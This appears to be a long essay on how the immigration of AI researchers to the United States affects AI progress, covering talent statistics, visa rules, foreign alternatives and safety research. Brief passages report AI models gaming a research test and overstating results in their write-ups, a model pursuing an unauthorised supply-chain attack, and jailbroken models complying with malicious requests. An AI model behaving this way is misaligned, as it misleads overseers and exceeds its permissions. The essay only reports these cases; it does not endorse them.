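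Universities have a limited number of permanent posts in mathematics, and that number depends on budgets, teaching needs and retirements. When an excellent candidate from Moscow takes one, someone else has to take a worse job or leave. Leading journals also publish a limited number of papers. The German chemists who came to America in the 1930s had a different effect, because many new inventors could enter their fields.

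AI companies have been much less constrained. A laboratory that doubles its staff in a year can hire both a newcomer and the local candidate. AI researchers can also publish online without waiting for space in a journal. The Soviet study is therefore probably a poor guide to AI companies while they are growing, though it may be a reasonable one for AI professors. It would become more relevant to companies if they stopped hiring.

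Even in a growing company, new researchers can compete with colleagues for compute. The production formula already accounts for this because it holds the number of chips constant. Subtracting the experiments that new researchers displace would count the same loss twice.

### Whether a few people make most of the difference

The formula also treats all researchers as interchangeable, which the history of the transformer suggests is wrong. Eight researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, and six of them were born outside the United States. If a few people produce most of the important ideas, attracting the right ten could matter more than attracting a thousand others.

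Suppose a tenth of researchers do nine-tenths of the useful work. Adding 10 per cent more researchers of every kind still raises effort by about 3 per cent. Adding 10 per cent more of only that top tenth raises it by 2.6 per cent, although total headcount grows by only 1 per cent. Adding 10 per cent more of everybody else raises it by 0.3 per cent. So if officials could identify outstanding researchers in advance, a small programme for them could speed up AI nearly as much as a large one for researchers of every kind.

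But a researcher who makes an important discovery isn't necessarily irreplaceable. Other teams may have been close to the same idea, and if so, the researcher sped up progress only by the time another team would have needed to find it. Some important work also happened outside America. In 2022, DeepMind, in London, worked out a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

Companies seem to consider some individual researchers extremely valuable, judging by what they pay. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta later reportedly agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Some of the stories were exaggerated. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers Meta hired from OpenAI's Zurich office, publicly denied that the three had received $100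 million bonuses.

Large pay offers can reflect a researcher's real contribution to progress. If a researcher directs experiments on chips that cost $1 billion a year and makes those experiments 5 per cent more useful, her work is worth $50 million a year to her employer. Her pay is high because she improves the use of so much compute.

Rivalry between companies can produce equally large offers with much less effect on the frontier. Suppose two companies share a market worth $10 billion in profit, and whichever hires a certain researcher will get 55 per cent of it, leaving 45 per cent for the other. Each company gains $1 billion by hiring her instead of letting its rival do so, and might offer her several hundred million dollars. Yet the total profit is $10 billion whichever company hires her, and AI may be no more capable in one case than in the other. A company that is behind may also pay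 a lot for a recruit who knows which of a competitor's methods work, but helping it catch up does not by itself advance the frontier.

These offers are even weaker evidence about migration. Most went to people already working in America, and the three in Zurich show that an American company can pay for talent in Europe. A salary offer also doesn't show how much of a researcher's value comes from being in the United States.

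### When AI does part of the research

AI does a growing share of AI research, which changes what an extra researcher adds. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure had been close to zero at the start of the year. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, adds that Claude collaborated with staff on about 90 per cent of their work and that more than 30,000 agents were working at the company at once.

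If Claude took over 26 per cent of the work and the staff spent the time they saved on more research of the same mix, total research work would rise by 35 per cent. With compute unchanged and a weight of 0.3 on research work, effort would rise by about 9 per cent, much less than the share of work Claude took over. Claude's help with other tasks would add to that. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

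AI has been less good at inventing new methods on its own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It asked them to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were, so a person would have to check everything.

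Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method in training but still failed to match it, which suggests that both having a good idea and carrying it out were bottlenecks. This was only one task, and AI models are improving quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, Claude's choice of what to try next at difficult points in a project was at least as good as the human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent the following April.

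A recruit matters less if AI can do the same work. Suppose there are 10,000 human researchers and AI does the work of another 30,000. Hiring 1,000 more people then increases the total by 2.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without AI, and raises effort by 0.7 per cent instead of 2.9 per cent.

But if AI can't do certain tasks, the people who do them may become more valuable. Suppose research work needs equal parts of human judgement and work that AI can do, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. When the two are in balance, 10 per cent more human judgement adds 4.8 per cent to research work. If the AI part becomes ten times as plentiful, the same increase in human judgement adds 9 per cent, because judgement is now the bottleneck. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become the new bottleneck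 at Anthropic.

Which effect is larger depends on how quickly AI learns the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both getting more AI research out of each chip and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. While that share is substantial, someone who can choose good projects and spot a misleading result may be worth more than before, though a recruit whose main skill is writing routine code is probably already worth less. Once only a tiny share of tasks remains, almost any extra person will add little.

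Compute still limits how much people can get done by directing teams of AI agents. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Each new hire at such a company might direct as much work as 100 people used to do, but only if there are enough chips to run the agents and their experiments. If the existing staff can already keep all the company's chips busy with useful work, a new hire helps only by improving the choice of projects.

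Better models could also start to produce still better models without any growth in staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9 per cent for the period since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. Below the threshold, sustained progress still depends on adding people and chips, and 3 per cent more effort brings advances forward by days or weeks. Above it, the same increase would shorten the remaining wait for any given level of ability by roughly 3 per cent. That would be about a month if the wait were three years, but by then AI might improve more in a month than it now does in a year.

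## Where researchers work when they do not move to the United States

The fourth step of the argument is that a researcher's home country loses less when she leaves than the United States gains. If her work in San Francisco makes better methods available a day sooner, but she would otherwise have done similar work in Beijing or London, her move speeds up the world's progress by less than a day. The difference between the gain and the loss depends on what researchers do if they don't move, and their options outside the United States have improved quickly, especially in China.

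### Where AI researchers come from and where they work

The best-known counts track researchers who publish at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, traces more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference and compares them with a smaller sample from 2022. The table gives the main results, with decimals from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

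| Share of authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 57% | 69% |

The researchers counted as "working" in a country include graduate students. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* states this for the 2022 edition, and the 2025 study kept the method of earlier editions. A researcher's country of origin is where they earned their first degree, regardless of citizenship. A Peking University graduate studying for a doctorate at Stanford therefore counts as a Chinese-origin researcher working in the United States.

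The number of researchers working in the United States can grow even as the American share falls. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors grew in proportion, the number working in the United States rose by about 60 per cent, the number working in China more than tripled, and the number of Chinese-origin authors working outside China nearly doubled. But a conference twice the size may be less selective, so some of this growth may come from people whose papers would not have been accepted before.

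The 2022 and 2025 samples also differ. The 2022 figures come from 867 authors whose papers were chosen at random, with a margin of error of 7 per cent. The 2025 figures come from career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). If people in China fill in their histories more often than people at American companies, the study overstates China's share. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) puts the American share in 2022 at 42 per cent, which would make the later fall smaller. Neither problem seems large enough to reverse the trend.

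The same shift appears at a second conference, ICLR. In April 2026, mainland China accounted for about 44 per cent of the ICLR papers from the top 50 institutions, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), and Chinese universities took the first four places. A ranking of institutions favours countries with a few very large ones, so the 44 per cent figure is better evidence of China's rise than of its exact share.

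Wider counts depend heavily on who qualifies as an AI researcher. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, cites a count by the data company Digital Science of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Stanford HAI, using data from the company Zeki, counts 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in the United States. The NeurIPS figures at least use a consistent definition.

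China keeps most of its own researchers but attracts very few from elsewhere. If 57 per cent of the 2025 authors had Chinese first degrees and 69 per cent of those worked in China, then about 97 per cent of the authors working in China had taken their first degree there. By the same arithmetic, around 65 per cent of those working in the United States had taken their first degree abroad. *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (IANS, 2026) reports that China has had difficulty recruiting foreigners even with special visas and research grants. So China is a realistic alternative to the United States mainly for people who grew up in China. An Indian or Iranian researcher whom the United States turns away is more likely to end up in Europe, Canada or their home country than in China.

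Other countries vary widely in how many researchers they keep. In 2025 the United States kept 89 per cent of the authors who took their first degree there, South Korea 77 per cent and Europe 60 per cent. MacroPolo found that nearly all Indian-origin researchers worked abroad in 2019, but a fifth worked in India by 2022. Over the same three years, the share of all top researchers working outside their country of origin fell from 55 to 42 per cent.

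Most of this shift therefore began before the latest American visa restrictions. Researchers submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers in May of that year, four months before the White House announced the $100,000 fee on H-1B petitions. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that more Chinese researchers are staying home because China's AI industry has more jobs and because American visa rules have tightened, especially for Chinese graduate students in science. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma, who co-wrote the study, also says that researchers are both pushed away from the United States and drawn to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. The United States has no restriction aimed at Korean students, so South Korea's high rate suggests that good jobs at home can be enough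 to keep researchers there.

### Why America can have a "net gain" while arrivals dry up

The Carnegie Endowment says that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and that China had a net loss of 1,729. This sounds like a year's migration, but the figures match a comparison between where people took their first degree and where they work now. The exact sample was 10,280 people, according to 凤凰网, which gives:

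> Working in the United States: 34.2% × 10,280 ≈ 3,516
>
> First degree from the United States: 13% × 10,280 ≈ 1,336
>
> Difference ≈ 2,180

We would get the true figure of 2,145 if the 13 per cent were 13.3 before rounding. The figure for China's loss also matches once we allow for rounding. America's gain "in 2025" therefore includes someone who left Shanghai for a doctorate in Boston in 2005, and the gain would have been almost the same if nobody had moved in 2025.

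The study's "balance of talent flows" is a similar comparison. For every author with an American first degree who works in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree work in the United States, compared with 46 in 2022. The ratio does not measure how many moved recently in either direction.

Stanford HAI measures something much closer to yearly movement. It reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89 per cent between 2017 and 2025, and by 80 per cent in the last year. The underlying chart shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), averaged over twelve months. The American figure peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. These appear to be monthly averages, because every country's figure for 2025 is a multiple of one twelfth. If so, the United States gained a net total of about 3,900 people in 2022 and 312 in 2025.

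Net migration can fall much faster than arrivals. Suppose 2,000 researchers arrive in one year and 400 leave, for a net gain of 1,600. If arrivals later drop to 1,600 and departures rise to 1,424, the net gain falls by 89 per cent to 176, even though arrivals fell by only a fifth. Stanford HAI's headline describes a collapse in the number of people moving to America, but the fall in its chart could equally reflect many more people leaving.

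The data also leave out talent in China. Zeki Data (2025) describes its subject as the top 800,000 people in AI, far more than publish at one conference, but it may largely miss China, the main foreign source of elite researchers. People also tend to update their online profiles some time after they move, which could make the most recent year look worse than it was.

The two findings are compatible because the United States still has a very large number of researchers from abroad, built up over decades, even though the number it adds each year has become small. Part of the decline is worldwide. The Center for Global Development's *Global Talent Mobility in 2025* reports that 8.5 per cent fewer highly skilled people changed countries in the year to August 2025 than in the year before. The number of AI researchers going to the United States fell much more sharply.

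A net gain of 312 people adds about 0.14 per cent to the 220,520 already there. If 1 per cent more researchers brings better methods forward by about a day, and the newcomers do average work, one year's net migration brings those methods forward by three or four hours. At the 2022 rate, it would bring them forward by about two days. These estimates would be too low if most of the newcomers were exceptional, or if they all joined the few companies at the frontier.

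### Those who stay and those who go back

Most Chinese researchers already in America stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 people with first degrees from Chinese universities who were studying or working at American institutions when they published at NeurIPS in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had moved to institutions elsewhere.

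Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere between about 79 and 92 per cent. The observed share is close to the historical rate, since around nine-tenths of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates have stayed long term. "American institution" here means one with its headquarters in America, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would count as having stayed. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that established researchers had returned in large numbers by 2025. The change has come earlier in researchers' careers, when students choose where to take a doctorate. Among 2019 NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China, 56 per cent were at American institutions and 37 per cent at Chinese ones.

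The ten who went to China did unusually well there. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. Only three of the 87 who stayed had founded companies. The contrast could easily be luck with such small numbers, and people with a business idea or an attractive offer have the most reason to go back. But it suggests that the number of researchers who leave understates what the United States loses.

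Yang Zhilin is the best-known of the ten. He finished his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015 and went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for a doctorate, where he was lead author of several widely cited papers with some of the most influential people in the field. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in Beijing. The company has raised more than $1 billion, and its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download and adapt. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, many American start-ups now build products on Kimi and other Chinese models because they offer more capability for the money.

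Yang's career can support arguments on both sides of the immigration debate. If staying in the United States had been easier, he might have founded a company in California, and Moonshot might not exist. If the United States had refused him a student visa in 2015, he would have missed several years alongside leading researchers, and China might have had a weaker company or the same company a little later. Someone else at Tsinghua might also have started a similar company, because Chinese investors were looking for AI companies to back in 2023. The case does show that a researcher's work can remain part of the American economy after the researcher leaves. It also shows that the United States can improve a researcher's skills and then lose that researcher, which a simple comparison of people who move and people who stay leaves out.

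### DeepSeek and training within China

DeepSeek shows how much a team can do when many of its members have never worked abroad. In April 2025, researchers from the Hoover Institution and Stanford examined who had written its first five papers. In June 2026, they extended the analysis to seven papers, including the one for its V4 model, and the number of authors had grown from 223 to 356.

They found career histories for 271 of the 356 authors. Of these, 145 people, or 53.5 per cent, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The share among all 356 could range from 41 per cent, if none of the other 85 had worked only in China, to 65 per cent, if all of them had. Even at the low end, over a hundred people helped to build models near the frontier without having studied or worked abroad.

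The core of the team looks more international. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and only ten of them had wholly Chinese careers. Eighty of the 356 researchers had been affiliated with an American institution, and they were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. The median for all the researchers was 681, though a few highly cited researchers can pull an average far above a median. Time in America may have made these people better, or American universities may have picked people who were already outstanding, as with the Olympiad medallists.

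The Hoover Institution also reports that 70.3 per cent of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China, and treats this as a sign that America trains people who then leave. The figure can't show that, because everyone in the sample had worked on a DeepSeek paper. People who went to America and stayed at Google or Stanford had almost no chance of being included. The 87 per cent in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up, which started from people who were in America, is a far better guide to whether Chinese researchers there stay or leave.

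China was producing important AI research long before DeepSeek. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua, took his doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he and his colleagues invented residual networks, a design that allows many more layers and that nearly all large models now use. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that their paper is the most cited of this century by *Nature*'s count. He later moved to America and now has posts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind. His most influential work depended on an American employer but not on moving to America.

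### American rules in 2025 and 2026

Several rules now make it harder or more expensive for researchers to enter the United States, though courts have blocked one of the most prominent. The table lists the rules that matter most for AI researchers.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fee of $100,000 | Charges employers for new H-1B petitions | A judge struck it down on 8 June 2026; the administration renewed it in September although the courts had blocked it |
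| Fee of $103,265 | Charges employers for H-1B petitions under the annual cap | Proposed in August 2026 and not yet in force in late September |
| H-1B selection by wage | Gives better odds to applicants with high pay for their occupation | In force since February 2026 |
| Four-year limit on student stays | Makes students apply for an extension if their course takes longer | Proposed in 2025 and still under consideration in June 2026 |
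| Gold Card | Speeds up a green card for people who pay $1 million and a $15,000 processing fee | Open to applicants since December 2025 |
| Proclamation of May 2020 | Bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers | In force |

The judge ruled that the $100,000 H-1B visa fee was a tax Congress had never authorised (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). In July an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend the ruling while the case continued. The administration's second fee goes through the ordinary process for making regulations, which may make it harder to challenge.

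Neither fee is likely to stop a leading AI company from hiring someone it badly wants. A $100,000 charge is small compared with a top researcher's pay, though it would matter more to a start-up hiring an engineer from abroad. The new wage-based selection system could also hurt younger researchers. It compares applicants with others in the same occupation, so an event planner who is well paid for that occupation could rank above an early-career AI engineer, as Kraus (2025) points out in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*. Kraus cites an estimate that the change would raise the median salary of H-1B recipients by only 3 per cent.

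Rules for international students probably affect more future researchers. International students make up 70 per cent of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields at American universities (Wang and Turner Lee, 2025, *Trump’s immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership*). In April 2025 the government abruptly cancelled the visas of 1,800 students at 280 colleges and universities. It reversed the decision later that month, but some students had already left the country and could not return.

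A four-year limit would affect most doctoral students, because doctorates usually take longer. In a survey that Kraus describes, 18 per cent of international students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay in the United States said they would definitely not have chosen the country under such a limit, and another 31 per cent said they probably would not have. People often exaggerate how strongly they would react to a hypothetical rule, and extensions might be easy to get. Still, if even a quarter of these students went elsewhere, the effect after five or six years could be larger than that of either fee.

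### What employers and workers do when entry is restricted

When a company can't bring someone to the United States, it can hire that person, or someone similar, in another country. The economist Britta Glennon measured how often this happens by combining visa records with data on the foreign offices of American multinationals. She compared companies that had relied heavily on H-1B visas with companies that had not, before and after the yearly cap dropped from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. She also used the 2007 and 2008 visa lotteries, in which some companies lost more applications than others by chance.

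Companies that lost access to visas hired more people abroad, mainly in Canada, India and China. They added about 0.4 jobs at their foreign offices for each visa refused, and the most international companies added about 0.9. Some of the other refused workers presumably found jobs with employers that Glennon's data do not cover, so 0.4 is a low estimate of how much work continues outside the United States.

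These workers were mostly programmers and engineers in the 2000s, and AI companies may respond differently. Google can offer a researcher a job at DeepMind in London, but a fifteen-person start-up with one office in San Francisco usually can't offer a job abroad, and a company that keeps its most secret work at headquarters may not want to. But top researchers are scarcer than programmers, so a company has more reason to accept an inconvenient location to hire one.

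Canada is the most common alternative near the United States. In 2017 the American government began to apply the H-1B rules more strictly, and its refusal rate for petitions rose to 15 per cent the next year. Agostina Brinatti, an economist, used Canadian records to compare groups of immigrants who had depended on the H-1B to different degrees. According to a summary of the research in NRI Pulse's *US Could Lose AI Edge if High-Skilled Immigration Slows, Hoover Article Warns*, many foreign computer scientists who might have gone to America joined Canadian companies instead. Canada's technology sector grew and exported more. American computer scientists earned slightly higher wages, but total American employment fell, partly because American companies had trouble finding specialists and faced more Canadian competition.

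Other figures also suggest that many people see Canada as a good substitute for the United States. Wang and Turner Lee report that Canada attracted nearly 40,000 foreign-born graduates of American universities between 2017 and 2021. In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to 10,000 H-1B visa holders, and applicants took all the places within two days. Some of them may have wanted the permit only as a backup and never moved.

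AI researchers in particular seem to pass through Canada. In the data Stanford HAI uses, Canada had strong net arrivals around 2020 but a net loss of about 85 people in 2025. Germany lost about 29 and India about 203. Britain gained about 62, more than any other country in the data except the United States. Britain has made entry fairly easy for such researchers by letting graduates of certain top universities around the world get a visa without a job offer.

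Restrictions can also change how many people learn the relevant skills. In the 1990s, the growth of the American technology industry encouraged many Indians to study computer science, according to research by the economist Gaurav Khanna. The H-1B cap kept many of them from moving to the United States, and they helped build India's software industry, which by the mid-2000s exported more software than America's. If moving to America becomes nearly impossible, fewer people may train for AI research in countries with few good jobs in the field, which would reduce the world's supply of researchers. Such a drop in training is less likely in China, where graduates can now have good careers without leaving.

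Keeping researchers at home might also deprive their colleagues of ideas from abroad. In the work on inventors discussed earlier, Marta Prato found that Europeans became more productive after a collaborator moved to the United States, apparently because emigrants pass on ideas from their new networks. If this is true of AI researchers, a country loses less than it seems to when one leaves, so it also gains less by preventing the move. This is probably true of a professor who keeps writing papers with former colleagues, but not of an OpenAI employee who isn't allowed to discuss her work.

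### How much of the work still gets done

None of these studies follows AI researchers whom the United States turned away, so any estimate of what happens to their work has to combine several kinds of evidence. The estimate is simplest to express as a share of the research the same person would have done in America. Some of that research is done in another country at about the same time, some is done later, often by another team, and some never happens.

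**China.** A Chinese researcher who doesn't go to the United States will nearly always work in China, which has strong universities, several companies close to the frontier and many able colleagues. On the Fulbright estimates, scientists do 43 per cent as much in a median-income country as in the United States, and 92 per cent as much in a very rich one. China's AI industry is more like that of a very rich country. Its main disadvantage is that American export controls leave it short of the best chips. A reasonable guess is that 75 per cent of the work gets done on time, though anything between 50 and 90 per cent is plausible.

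**Europe.** If researchers from rich countries gain between nothing and a third by moving, those who stay do 75 to 100 per cent as much as they would in the United States. A researcher at DeepMind in London is probably near the top of that range, as was anyone at OpenAI's office in Zurich. Someone at a university with few chips is probably near the bottom or below it. Only 60 per cent of Europe's own NeurIPS authors stay there, and ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford have both dropped out of the Carnegie Endowment's list of top institutions. Europe may therefore not have enough top jobs for everyone who would otherwise leave. About 85 per cent seems right for an average researcher.

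**Canada.** The range for Canada is perhaps 80 to 100 per cent. Canadian companies can buy the same chips and cloud services as American ones, and American companies have laboratories there. A researcher in Toronto can also join video calls with California during working hours. The range applies both to Canadians who stay and to foreigners who go there because they can't get an American visa. It would be too high for someone who waits a year for permission to enter Canada and does little research in the meantime.

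The table also includes a guess that other people, or the same researcher, will eventually supply three-fifths of the missing work, because rival teams often pursue similar ideas.

| Where the researcher works instead | Done elsewhere at about the same time | Delayed | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Europe | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| Canada | 90% | 6% | 4% |

The differences between the rows are smaller than the uncertainty in each, but the rows are still useful for checking the opening sum, in which a researcher produced 1 unit at home and 1.5 in the United States. On these guesses, someone who produces 1 unit in China would produce 1.33 in the United States, so the move adds a third of a unit rather than half. It adds 0.18 for a European and 0.11 for a Canadian. A researcher from a country with little AI research, who could not get into any of these places, would lose far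 more by staying home.

However, the same amount of research does not always advance the frontier by the same amount. A researcher at a Chinese company that is some months behind may spend half a year rediscovering a training method that an American company already uses and keeps secret. That helps her employer catch up but does not improve the world's most capable systems. If she finds something new, her company may publish it, as DeepSeek did with R1, and then American companies can use it too. A company in San Francisco might have kept the same discovery to itself for a year.

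## Whether research in the home country is safer

A researcher who stays in Montreal or London might do different work, perhaps at a government institute or a university instead of a company, and that could make the world safer even if she got just as much done. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so this version combines points people have made about other subjects, mostly companies that hire academics.

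The most familiar argument is that commercial pressure is weaker outside the United States. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, founded the nonprofit laboratory LawZero there in June 2025. In its launch announcement, LawZero (2025) promised to prioritise safety over "commercial imperatives". The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reports that he doubts companies such as OpenAI will stay true to their original missions.

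Home countries also need experts and teachers. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) quotes Bengio's 2017 remark that universities and governments need AI expertise too but could never match private salaries. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Britain's AI minister, Narayan, argued for expertise in government by recalling that Parliament passed laws during the Industrial Revolution to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors at first.

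Researchers outside the big companies may also have more time for work in the public interest. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, studies how AI could influence people's opinions and how society could become more resilient to it. Few customers would pay for either kind of research. Researchers spread across more employers may also try a wider range of approaches to making AI safe.

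### Experts inside the British government

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best example of what a country can do with researchers who stay. In June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. AI companies let it test their leading models before release. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

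Testing AI for dangerous abilities takes a lot of computing because low-budget tests can miss them. An AI agent that fails to break into a network in ten attempts may succeed if given a thousand. A UK institute warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Few university departments could afford such tests.

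Researchers in London can do useful safety work on models that Californian companies built. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published an analysis of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other programs rely on). The same month it set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need.

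However, many of the institute's leaders gained their expertise at AI companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They would probably be less useful to the British government if they had never worked for an AI company. A researcher may serve their government better after a few years in California than after a whole career at home, provided they return.

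The institute also depends on the companies' goodwill, because it can't test an unreleased model that a company refuses to share. The government's new AI biosecurity laboratory will depend on them even more. Its public budget is £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

A government does not need many experts, though, so losing a few can matter a lot. If American companies hired 20 of the institute's technical staff, Britain could lose up to a fifth of its capacity to test frontier models, while the companies would gain little. This is probably the strongest argument for keeping researchers at home, but it applies to perhaps a few hundred people in each country.

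### Montreal's alternative

Montreal has had a large group of AI researchers for years, most of them connected with Mila, an institute Bengio founded. Many do public-interest work, but researchers who stay in Montreal can still go into business. Mila runs a full-time, four-month programme for scientists who want to start technology companies.

LawZero is a better test of whether a laboratory can escape commercial pressure. It began with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By 2026 it had about 30 people. In September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million), according to LawZero (2026). The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership to use computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys,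 2026). Even the full amount is about a tenth of the first funding round of Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco.

Most large AI companies train agents, which pursue goals, while LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, aims to build a system that only predicts. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical framework for it in July 2026, and Bengio summarises the argument on his website. The system learns from statements with their context, so its training data might record that a certain person made a claim instead of presenting the claim as true. It then uses that evidence to estimate how likely any new statement is to be true. Bengio and his colleagues argue that such a system could predict an agent's actions and their consequences without having goals of its own.

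A predictor like this could guard other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was above a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, it would stop an agent from running a command that had a 2 per cent chance of deleting a hospital's records. If the companies' own safety methods all share a weakness, a guard that works differently might catch harmful actions that they miss.

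But this argument is about how a properly trained predictor would behave, and nobody has yet shown that it works in a system as capable as the best commercial models. Even this project might speed up capabilities, because someone could use a very accurate predictor to build a better agent, one that chooses the actions predicted most likely to succeed.

LawZero became a nonprofit partly to insulate its research from governments as well as markets, according to The Decoder, yet two governments may now provide most of its money. These governments don't need LawZero to sell anything, so it is still under less pressure than OpenAI to release products. But politicians may expect a national success story or local jobs in return for C$300 million.

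Canada's government has far less AI expertise of its own than Britain's, even though Canada has plenty of AI researchers to hire. It set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of what the British institute spends. Keeping researchers in the country therefore doesn't give officials much expertise unless the government also pays for it.

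### European universities and Chinese laboratories

University groups have less money and computing power than any of these institutes, but some problems need little of either. In 2024 a team from ETH Zurich, Google DeepMind and several other institutions showed how to extract part of two OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the ordinary paid service. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. A researcher in Zurich can find security flaws like this without working inside a company, but she can't easily study how a frontier model changes during training, because companies rarely let outsiders watch.

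A researcher who stays in Beijing has good colleagues in safety research. Researchers at Peking University have published well-known work on training models to be both helpful and harmless. One of their methods, Safe RLHF, scores helpfulness and harm separately and trains the model to maximise helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit, so greater helpfulness can't make up for too much harm. In 2025 the group won a best-paper award at a leading language-processing conference for evidence that models tend to revert towards their earlier behaviour after safety training.

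Whether Chinese companies use such research is a separate question. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested DeepSeek's models with a common technique for getting round safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. American officials have a motive to find fault with Chinese models, and newer models may do better, but the gap was very large. There is little reason to think an engineer's work would be safer at DeepSeek than at an American company.

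Pressure in China may also come from the state. *Strategic High Skill Immigration* argues that authoritarian governments can conscript scientists for work on weapons, citing Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California. American officials accused him of being a communist, kept him under house arrest for five years and sent him to China in 1955. He later led China's missile programme. Few AI researchers will have careers like Qian's, but his case is a serious objection to the idea that research is safer when scientists stay in their home country. It also shows that how a country treats immigrants after they arrive matters.

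### What students lost when AI professors left

The best evidence on teaching comes from Gofman and Jin, whose paper later appeared in the Journal of Finance. They searched LinkedIn for professors at North American universities who left for industry between 2004 and 2018. They found 211, of whom 149 joined companies and 62 founded start-ups. Seventy of the 211 also kept a university post. Gofman and Jin then looked at 504 founders of AI companies who had graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018.

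They calculated the share of AI professors who had left each university over the previous few years, and repeated this for each year. They compared each university with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed advantages such as Stanford's location, and allowed for anything that affected every university in the same year. When the share of tenured professors leaving was one standard deviation higher, which is a typical difference, about 5 per cent fewer graduates went on to found AI companies. Those who did raised 20 per cent less early funding, or $1.66 million less on average.

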